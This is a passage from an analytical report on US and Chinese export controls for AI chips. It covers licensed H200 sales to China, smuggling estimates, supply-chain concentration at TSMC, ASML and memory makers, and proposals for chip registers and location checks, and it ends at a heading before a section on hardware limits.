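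In that time, companies asked to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868, or about one in four. The number requested is a poor guide to how many chips China would have received. Under the 50% cap, approving every request would have required American customers to take almost 7 million of the two models, more than the 5.9 million accelerators of all types that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

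Four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The numbers come from Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The dates come from ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|
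| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | |
| Total | 879,868 | |

The four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. In February the Pentagon published a list that included Alibaba, Baidu and BYD but then withdrew it, so Tencent was the only one of the four listed when BIS approved the sales. Tencent's share was 17%.

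Being on this list doesn't by itself prevent a company from getting an export licence. The list mainly affects defence contracts, and the Pentagon can include a company for its links to military-civil fusion even if nearly all its customers are civilians. The January rule uses the export regulations' separate definition of a military end user. The Pentagon can therefore call Tencent a military company while another part of the government accepts that its chips are for civilian use.

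Former US official Chris McGuire found it "astonishing" that companies with this label got over 30% of the chips, and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon took the one-in-four approval rate as a sign that officials were selective. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) cites both. The records give McGuire some support, because every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", including those that named two Chinese intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast called fake companies. The New York Times found empty offices at both and links to sanctioned companies.

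Reports conflict over how much BIS cut individual requests. ServerNews reports that BIS approved the requests for Tencent, Baidu and BYD in full, but approved 75,000 of the 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted. But J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) describes a 19 December application for 445,000 H200s for Tencent alone. Nvidia may have replaced that application with a smaller one.

The approvals also don't show how many chips were delivered. As of 11 May, the records listed the approved chips as "approved, not shipped". A licence permits a sale, but the buyer must still order the chips and the Chinese government must let them in. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

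Deliveries increased after that. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $2.4 billion from sales of H200s and related chips in China. If it received about $30,000 per chip, that revenue would represent about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

If 1% of the chips approved for legal sale reached the PLA, it would gain about 8,800 accelerators, a large number by military standards. All 540 requests for named chips in WireScreen's study would have given it slightly fewer if each had been for sixteen chips. The published licence records do not show that any licensed chip has gone to the military.

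### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government restricted H200 imports even after the United States allowed them. In July, it was reportedly ready to permit limited purchases. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said these purchases were meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in the country's AI industry, and that technological self-sufficiency remained the long-term goal.

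The first Nvidia H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Chinese officials grant case by case. Each company reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 H200s, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the power to run them. At 700 watts each, 200,000 H200s need 140 megawatts, not counting cooling or other equipment.

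These limits make it hard to say how much US licensing policy mattered in 2026. For much of the year, the Chinese government held back more of the approved chips than the US government did.

### Chips that arrive without a licence

Smuggled chips leave few records, so estimates of their number are rough. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been as fast as an H100, they would have supplied about two thirds as much computing power as the 507,000 Ascend chips that Huawei shipped that year. At the low end of the range, 10,000 H100s would have supplied about 5% as much.

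The investigative group C4ADS looked for documented cases and counted 56 restricted chips in university purchases. The chips cost $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each. They were often small items in large contracts for many products, and the sellers were usually regional companies with no established right to sell Nvidia goods.

The buyers' stated purposes were mostly civilian. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists a state telecommunications institute that bought four A100s for a communications management system. It also lists Shanghai Maritime University, which wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely but had not yet awarded the contract. The university has worked for a ship design institute that belongs to a state defence manufacturer. It may have wanted the chips for the terminal, as it stated, but purchase documents can't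 show whether a buyer also uses its chips for other work.

In trade data from 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one server with eight accelerators.

At $30,000 each, the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate would cost $4.2 billion, over 300 times the value of the shipments C4ADS traced. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. That is surely right, but it doesn't show that the true number is close to 140,000.

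Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg and The New York Times have reported that it was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, and US officials have been examining its business. Investigators want to know whether the chips stayed in the data centres they were meant for, and who ultimately controls them. C4ADS traced the company's complicated ownership and found that some of the people behind it may have ties to China.

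If two thirds of the $4.6 billion went on accelerators at $30,000 each, Megaspeed bought about 100,000 chips. Large imports and unclear ownership don't prove that it diverted any of them, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had found no sign of diversion. Chinese customers could also have used the chips remotely while they stayed in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal until the November rule. A Chinese company can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia much as it would on smuggled chips in Shenzhen, so an estimate of smuggling alone understates how much restricted computing power China could use.

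### Slower military AI or faster Chinese production?

Supporters argue that the controls slow China's military AI by limiting the whole country's computing power. Opponents reply that the controls push Chinese buyers towards Chinese chips, which gives companies such as Huawei the money and experience to catch up. Both effects can occur at once, so the dispute is largely about their size and timing.

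TPP makes it possible to compare the chips at stake. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, including 430,000 of the 910C model. A 910C performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 12,800. If the others average about half an H100's score, or roughly 7,900, Huawei's output for the year is

430,000 × 12,800 + 1,070,000 × 7,900 ≈ 14 billion

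The 879,868 chips that BIS approved would also have a combined score of about 14 billion if all were H200s. Delivering them would have given China about as much new computing power as Huawei's output for the year. The roughly 80,000 that Nvidia seems to have delivered in one quarter added about a tenth of that. This comparison does not include memory and software, where Nvidia also has an advantage.

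China's decision to admit some H200s is good evidence that the chip shortage is hurting the country. Its government wants self-sufficiency and would have had little reason to let in American chips if Chinese ones were meeting the country's needs.

The effect on military projects is harder to see. Most of the projects in public tenders needed only a few chips, and suppliers kept offering restricted ones after 2022. Even if the PLA bought 9,000 Ascend chips, they would be well under 1% of Huawei's output for 2026. The controls probably matter more for uses that depend on the best Chinese models, because training those models takes tens of thousands of chips.

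Opponents of the controls can point to the rise in Huawei's production of Ascend chips, from 507,000 in 2024 to an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. James writes that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market and that the H200 came too late for Nvidia. ServerNews reports that Tencent expects the November rule to set everyone back but help China's chip industry.

However, that growth is weak evidence about Chinese manufacturing, because most of the Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 probably contained dies from TSMC. The drive for self-sufficiency is also hard to attribute to the chip controls alone, because China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before 2022, and it limited H200 imports in 2026 when Washington was willing to allow more. China might have kept pursuing self-sufficiency even if the United States had sold it more chips.

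In 2026, Huawei had more customers than it could supply. Its main difficulties were defective dies and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, and separate US and allied controls on chipmaking machines and memory make both problems worse. Under these conditions, an Nvidia H200 sold to Tencent mostly adds to China's computing power and displaces few of Huawei's Ascend chips. A ban on Nvidia's chips would help Huawei grow if it lacked customers.

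The opponents' argument becomes stronger over a longer period. Chinese developers who can't count on Nvidia have a reason to rewrite their programs for Huawei's chips, and they may not switch back. Guaranteed demand also makes it safer for SMIC and Chinese memory companies to invest in new factories, even if those take years to produce much. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies will probably have run out by 2027, so its output that year should show much more clearly how far Chinese factories have progressed.

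## How concentrated chip supply is and who can use that position

US export rules apply so widely because every advanced AI chip depends on a few companies, most of which are American or rely on American technology. But a large market share doesn't by itself let a company decide what armies do with AI. To stop a military project, a supplier has to know about it, be able to refuse, and sell something the customer can't get elsewhere.

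### What the market shares count

TSMC's share of the foundry market depends heavily on how that market is defined. TrendForce puts it at 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's annual report gives only 40% for 2025, because TSMC also counts packaging, testing, mask-making and companies such as Intel that make their own chips. Focus Taiwan puts TSMC's 2025 sales at $122.5 billion, which is 69.9% of a market of about $175 billion by TrendForce's definition and 40% of a $305 billion market by TSMC's.

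Neither definition singles out the advanced processes that accelerators need. TSMC earned 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025 from processes at 7 nm and below. If wafers brought in 85% of its sales, its advanced business was worth

$122.5 billion × 0.85 × 0.74 ≈ $77 billion

Samsung, the second-largest foundry, had sales of $12.6 billion from older and advanced processes combined. Even if all of that had come from advanced processes, TSMC would still have had 86% of the two companies' advanced-process sales.

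The table compares the main steps in making an accelerator. The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), the packaging figure from Zeng (2026) of the market research company IDC, and the accelerator figures from Epoch AI.

| Step | Main suppliers | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry work, all processes | TSMC 72.5% | Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 |
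| Foundry work, 7 nm and below | TSMC at least 86% | Estimated 2025 revenue of TSMC and Samsung only |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML 100% | Companies that build them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Sales in the second quarter of 2026, rounded |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 125,000 wafers a month | A capacity target for CoWoS, not a share |
| Accelerators | Nvidia 5.9 million, Huawei 1.5 million | Estimated production in 2026, in units |

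ASML's monopoly covers only its most advanced machines. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the company sold 535 systems in 2025, including measuring and inspection equipment as well as lithography machines. Tom's Hardware reports that a third of its machines went to China, where chipmakers use the older types. ASML also depends on 5,100 suppliers. It can raise production only gradually, partly because it relies on the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, as heise online's *Lithography systems* explains.

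Shares of the high-bandwidth memory market can change quickly. Samsung had only 15% of sales a year earlier, so a customer that loses one supplier may find another. But SK Hynix and Samsung, which together have 83% of the market, are both South Korean, so the South Korean government could restrict far more of the supply than either company could.

Customers can also buy accelerators from AMD instead of Nvidia, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC makes most of these chips, so changing the designer doesn't remove the dependence on Taiwan. TSMC now leads more in volume than in technology. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market before TSMC did. However, TSMC planned to start increasing output at five 2 nm factories in 2026, according to TechNode (2026).

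### What TSMC knew about Phytium

Phytium, a Chinese company that designs server processors, is the best-documented case of a foundry's chips reaching a military project through a commercial customer. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), traced Phytium's chips to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center in Sichuan. A PLA major general runs the centre, and the United States put it on the Entity List in 1999 for contributing to the spread of missiles.

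In May 2016, the centre unveiled a supercomputer to help design aircraft and missiles. Its scientists said in papers from 2018 and 2019 that they had done their calculations on Phytium chips. Former US officials and Western analysts who know the centre's work connect it to hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, but the papers don't discuss these weapons. The connection is plausible because designers of such a missile have to compare hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag. Iain Boyd, an aerospace researcher at the university, told the newspaper that this could take a decade without supercomputers.

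TSMC made the chips but did not deal with Phytium directly. Alchip, a Taiwanese company, completed the last stage of the design and dealt with TSMC's factories. Phytium had signed an agreement with Alchip that the chips were not for military use, and had said its customers were civilians. TSMC told the newspaper it knew of no product it had made that was destined for military use. Taiwan's economy minister also said that, as far as she knew, none of the chips had a military end use (Taipei Times, 2021).

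Business records on Phytium gave reason to doubt this. They showed that the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a laboratory of the National University of Defense Technology, was one of the company's founders in 2014. The United States put both the laboratory and the university on the Entity List in 2015.

On 8 April 2021, the Commerce Department added Phytium itself to the list. Cho reports in *First Enforcement of US Supercomputer Sanctions... TSMC Halts Supply to Phytium* that within a week TSMC had decided to accept no new orders from the company. A foundry can end supply quickly once a government gives it a legal reason. Before the listing, TSMC had little incentive to investigate a paying customer. Mark Li, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said it was "not TSMC's job to be a policeman for the United States".

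The cut-off came almost five years after the centre unveiled its supercomputer, and it did not affect the chips already installed there. China has also built newer supercomputers with its own processors. Tom's Hardware reports that one of them, the Tianhe Xingyi, may use a successor to Phytium's chips, and that another has 20,480 Chinese-designed processors and no GPUs, and reaches 1.54 million trillion operations a second. It is unclear how much sooner China would have built such machines if Phytium had kept its access to TSMC.

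A cut-off mainly stops an armed force's computing power from growing. Suppose an army has 10,000 accelerators and 5% of them fail each year. After five years without deliveries, it still has about 7,700 (10,000 × 0.95⁵). If its rival doubles its computing power every year, the army falls behind by a factor of about 40. That gap seriously handicaps the army in training large models, but it hardly matters for a weapon simulation the army could already run.

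### What chipmakers can't see

After investigators found its dies in Huawei accelerators, TSMC said in its annual report that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products, as quoted by the Taipei Times (2025). The company also says it can't tell from the design information it receives who designed a chip or where it will end up, according to Fiona Jackson's *TSMC* (2025).

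The scale of the business makes this believable. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, and those customers sell to distributors and equipment makers that TSMC may never deal with. Commercial servers and military supercomputers can use the same processor, so TSMC can't tell from the chip which one it is for.

However, TSMC also had a reason to stress its ignorance, since it faced a possible $1 billion fine over the Huawei dies. A foundry can measure a die's area, estimate its speed, and ask why a small, little-known company wants hundreds of thousands of large AI chips. It can often recognise an accelerator even if it can't tell what the final buyer will use it for, so performance limits are easier for a foundry to apply than bans on military use.

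A chip designer knows its product better but has the same trouble with resale. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes Chinese research from 2024 that used an Nvidia TX2i, an older embedded module, for a hypersonic weapon. The module cost a few hundred dollars, was widely available online and not subject to US export controls. Nvidia could stop making such a product, but it can't recall the ones it has sold.

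### What a cloud provider can switch off

Cloud companies keep the hardware, so they can cut off a customer's access to it at any time. Microsoft did this to an Israeli military unit in 2025.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later. It said its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

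On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review had found preliminary evidence supporting the press reports, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025).

Microsoft acted only seven weeks after the first report, without a government order. But it learned of the problem from journalists. A cloud company can easily see how much storage and computing a customer uses, but it usually can't inspect the customer's data without breaking the confidentiality promises that all its customers depend on.

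Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment. If the unit succeeded, Microsoft's decision delayed and inconvenienced it but did not end the surveillance. The surveillance would have ended only if the other large cloud companies had also refused to host the data and the unit had lacked servers of its own.

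### China's controls on foreign armed forces

A government can force every company under its jurisdiction to refuse a customer. The United States has done this with chips, and China has done it with materials. China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines over 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars and missiles. China also dominates the production of gallium, a metal used in radar chips.

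The table shows how China's main controls stood in early December 2026. Dual-use goods are those with both civilian and military uses.

| Control | Who or what it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 ban on dual-use exports to the US military | US military users and uses | In force |
| 2024 ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | All buyers in the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
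| April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | All foreign buyers | In force |
| October 2025 expansion of the rare-earth controls | More elements, and some goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| October 2026 list of AI technologies | Transfers of Chinese technology abroad | Draft; exporters must register some transfers |

China kept its ban on sales to the US military when it relaxed its other restrictions after a 2025 summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls* calls the ban the most consequential of the remaining restrictions. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirmed on 24 November that it still applied. The pause on rare-earth export controls was also due to end that month, but China extended it by two months on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's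 *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

China's suspended October 2025 rules are its closest equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required export permits for certain magnets, coating materials and parts made outside China if Chinese rare earths supplied at least 0.1% of their value, which is 50 cents for a $500 motor. The ministry would in principle have refused all applications for foreign military users. It would have decided case by case on goods for making logic chips at 14 nm or smaller and for developing AI with potential military uses.

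If China had enforced these rules strictly, it could have slowed both weapon production and chip factories abroad. But the ministry would have had the same problem as TSMC, because it planned to rely on a written declaration that each seller would pass to the next buyer, and one dishonest company in the chain could make that declaration unreliable. A magnet maker, for example, might supply both a carmaker and a missile maker. Reuters found in 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico while China's ban on direct sales was in force.

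China's draft export control list of October 2026 covers technology instead of materials. It would prohibit exports of AI agents that serve national defence and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would also restrict exports of methods for designing AI chips that stack or closely join several pieces of silicon, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

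The draft would change little for foreign armed forces. It does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, or access to models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign army could keep using any Chinese model it had already downloaded. The draft would matter more if Chinese companies stopped releasing the parameters of their best new models.

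China and the United States have both traded export controls for concessions. In May 2025, the US government told the leading suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China, then lifted the restriction in July as part of an agreement that also eased rare-earth exports. A government that bargains with a control can't also promise to keep the product from a foreign army permanently. So far, China has not traded away its ban on sales to US military buyers.

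### Why seizing Taiwan's factories would not supply weapons

An invader that captured TSMC's factories in Taiwan could not keep them running for long. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis.

Extreme ultraviolet machines depend particularly on their maker, ASML, which employs specialists and stocks parts for the frequent maintenance they need. The parts come from many companies, so an invader would also need the cooperation of those companies' governments. Other machines in the factory come largely from the United States and Japan, and a single missing type of machine or chemical can stop production.

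Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the most advanced machines remotely. According to its unnamed sources, ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could do this when they discussed a possible invasion of Taiwan. Nobody has publicly shown how the shutdown works, and an invader might prevent it by disconnecting the machines in time, though the invader would then also lose the manufacturer's remote help. The lack of parts and service is therefore a more dependable obstacle than a remote shutdown.

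Even if an invader captured a working TSMC factory, it would be full of other companies' products. TSMC's total capacity exceeded 17 million wafers in 2025. If each wafer spends about three months in production, the company's factories hold up to 4 million unfinished wafers, nearly all for phones, computers and other civilian goods. To make a missile processor instead, the invader would need a chip design made for TSMC's process, new masks, and months of production and testing. It would also need TSMC's engineers, many of whom might have fled or might refuse to help.

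The invader could still use finished chips from warehouses, including any accelerators and processors for embedded modules. These could be valuable, but the supply would be limited to the existing stock.

An invasion of Taiwan would do more to deny chips to other countries than to supply China. The United States and its allies would lose most of their supply of new accelerators, while Huawei could continue to order from SMIC in mainland China. Huawei makes only about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia, and much slower ones, but they would become a large share of the world's remaining production. The Chinese government might therefore see some military benefit in the loss of TSMC, even if it expected to capture nothing usable. It would have to weigh this against the damage to China's own economy, since Chinese companies also buy Taiwanese chips.

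### Requisition and priority orders

Countries that already have large data centres could keep using them without new chip deliveries. In a major war, a government could take over domestic civilian accelerators and switch them from running chatbots to military work. A single data centre with 100,000 accelerators probably has many times as many as the PLA sought in all the requests WireScreen counted.

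Governments can usually buy this computing power rather than seize it. In 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. If the military needed more, it could offer a higher price before using force.

US law also limits outright seizure. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The companies that own the largest data centres have the money and lawyers to fight a similar order, though Congress would probably grant the authority in a war that threatened the country. China's government has clearer legal authority, because a 2010 law on national defence mobilisation allows it to requisition civilian property.

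To get new chips, the United States can use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress must periodically renew. The act allows the president to make companies accept defence orders and fill them before commercial ones. This can reduce the wait for a military chip at an American factory, but processing the chip still takes months and can't start without a design.

This power has little direct effect in Taiwan. US officials could ask TSMC for early delivery, and would probably get it, but they could not enforce an American order in a Taiwanese factory. The power is also less useful for accelerators than for custom weapon parts, because an armed force that urgently needs accelerators can take over ones already in civilian use, while there is no civilian stock of M-code receiver chips.

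### New factories in the United States

TSMC's factories in Arizona would extend this power to some of the world's most advanced chip production. The first factory began volume production of 4 nm chips in the last quarter of 2024. By the time of its 2025 annual report, TSMC had finished the building for a second factory, was installing systems there for 3 nm and newer processes, and had started building a third. It planned three more factories, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre.

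TSMC's Arizona factories will reduce the dependence on Taiwan slowly. In 2022, TSMC expected the first two to make a combined total of more than 600,000 wafers a year. That would be about 3.5% of the 17 million wafers its factories could process in 2025, though that capacity includes many wafers for old, simple chips. TSMC still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan. It was bringing its 2 nm factories there into production while it equipped the second Arizona site for 3 nm.

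An accelerator also needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC's own packaging lines for these chips will remain in Asia until its Arizona packaging plants open. Most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korean companies. If war closed the routes to Taiwan and South Korea, American factories might produce good processor dies that nobody could turn into complete accelerators. Many military chips need neither advanced packaging nor this memory, so domestic wafers could help the US make radios and radars sooner than they could help it equip data centres.

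TSMC also started volume production in Kumamoto, Japan, at the end of 2024, and a second factory there is due to make 3 nm chips. Its factory under construction in Dresden will use processes from 28 to 12 nm, which suit many car and military chips. If these plans succeed, fewer chips will come from places within easy reach of Chinese missiles, but TSMC will still own the factories and depend on the same few suppliers for its machines.

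This diversification carries a risk for Taiwan. Some Taiwanese argue that foreign dependence on TSMC gives the United States a strong reason to defend the island. American factories would weaken that reason a little, although their output is still far too small to replace Taiwan's.

### Restraint or advantage for one side

People who think concentration restrains military AI point out that many companies and countries have to cooperate to make an advanced chip. An accelerator typically depends on American design, Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese manufacturing and Korean memory. No country can quickly build all of this by itself, so each supplier could in theory refuse to support a dangerous programme. Restraint would be much harder if dozens of countries could make such chips at home.

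The United States and its partners have mostly used their position in the chip supply chain against rivals. Ou Si-fu of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research told The Washington Post in 2021 that TSMC's chips ended up in military use in both the United States and China, and that Taiwan lacked the leverage and the will to impose export bans. TSMC made chips for the F-35 fighter and for Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Washington then cut off Phytium's supply but not that of American weapon makers.

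The suppliers also have reasons to side with the United States. North American customers provided 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, compared with 9% from China, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. The Netherlands and South Korea are US treaty allies. They could refuse to supply an American military AI project, but they would have to care more about stopping it than about their security ties with the United States.

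The Microsoft case is the best evidence for the first view, because an American company withdrew services from the military of a close US ally. But Microsoft withdrew them from only one unit and for one use, and it did not have to give up its business with the rest of the Israeli state. Its decision also did not depend on chips being scarce or on only a few foundries making them.

On this evidence, concentrated chip supply has done much more to give the United States and its partners an advantage than to limit military AI in general. Supporters of export controls consider that a good result because they trust these governments more than China's. The advantage is greatest in training large models and much smaller in drones and simulations, where older or cheaper chips are often enough.

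China's position in rare earths makes the US advantage in chips less secure. The United States can't tighten chip controls without considering which materials China might withhold in return, and the truces that expire in January 2027 give both governments a reason to hold back. So far, that mutual dependence has restrained their use of trade controls more visibly than their work on military AI.

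## Proposals for controlling military use after chips are sold

Most controls on chips apply before delivery, when an exporter requests a licence or a foundry decides whether to accept an order. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed ways to keep some control afterwards by recording who owns each chip, checking where it is, or building limits into the hardware. How much these measures could restrain an army depends partly on how many chips its AI needs.

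### How much computing military AI needs

A drone that recognises its own targets needs only one embedded module, such as a Jetson Orin.

A headquarters that wants to run a large language model itself needs between one server and several. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the stored parameters of the best freely downloadable models at about one terabyte. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so one server can just hold such a model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*. At one byte per parameter, it needs

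2,800 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per chip ≈ 20 chips

and some extra memory for the text that users are working on. Three servers of eight would be a realistic minimum, and a large staff might need two copies of the model.

Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's spokesman gave the higher figure when he argued that the Chinese military's purchases were too small to matter.

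| Military use | Chips | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding one drone | 1 embedded module | up to 25 watts |
| Running a language model for a headquarters | about 8 to 50 H200s | about 6 to 35 kilowatts |
| Training a leading model | 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators or more | 7 to 70 megawatts or more |

Given a few months, several hundred H200s are enough to train a model somewhat behind the leaders, such as DeepSeek's V3.

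Chip controls work best against large training runs, which they can prevent even if some chips are diverted. Suppose a country has a million accelerators and 1% of them reach its armed forces against the rules. Those 10,000 chips could run language models for 400 headquarters with three servers each, but they are only a tenth of what the largest training runs need. Keeping language models out of headquarters would require a regulator to account for nearly every accelerator, and keeping them out of drones would require controlling cheap modules that hobbyists buy.

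### Registers of chips

A register would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner and location from the factory onwards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes this as the first step towards a chip treaty, followed by a record of every transfer, with random audits. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide register combined with identity checks on buyers.

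The mathematics of random audits favours the detection of large diversions. If inspectors check a share p of all registered chips, and n chips are missing, the chance that they discover at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors check one chip in a thousand, their chance of detecting a loss is 2% when 20 chips are missing, 63% when 1,000 are missing and over 99.9% when 10,000 are missing. They would therefore almost certainly notice the loss of enough chips for a training cluster, but would probably overlook the loss of enough for a headquarters system.

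There is no international register of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but wouldn't require it to. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because a later treaty could use it. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but she quotes the bill's text.

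A register records only who holds a chip, so it doesn't show whether the chip is used for military or civilian work. When the PLA arranged to buy GPU time from Paratera, even a perfect register would have listed the chips' owner but not the customer.

### Location checks

A location check estimates how far a chip is from a server whose position is known. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the time until the reply arrives sets an upper limit on the distance. If a reply takes 10 thousandths of a second, the chip is at most

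300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore quickly enough can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slower response proves much less, because the network may have caused the delay.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compares this method with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It concludes that the most robust feasible system would be automatic checks of this type, followed by physical inspections of suspicious cases, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. CSET expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that one body should know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent organisation should run the servers.

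Part of the technology for locating chips after sale already exists. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

The chip industry has been more doubtful in public. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives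 put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster's account is still easy to believe given CSET's assessment.

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The department could choose automatic location checks, but it could also accept periodic inspections or statements from companies. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not be in place until about the end of 2030. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

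Congress was close to passing the measure in early December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a package of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them, including this one, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Another of the three would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200, to China for at least 18 months. The House's text of the defence bill now contains all three, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The Chinese government had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply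 chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

Location checks would help most against smuggling across borders. They would do little to stop an approved buyer in Shanghai from using a chip for military work, because the chip would still be in its licensed location. The checks would also be too imprecise to distinguish an army base from a bank in the same city.

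### Hardware that enforces agreed limits

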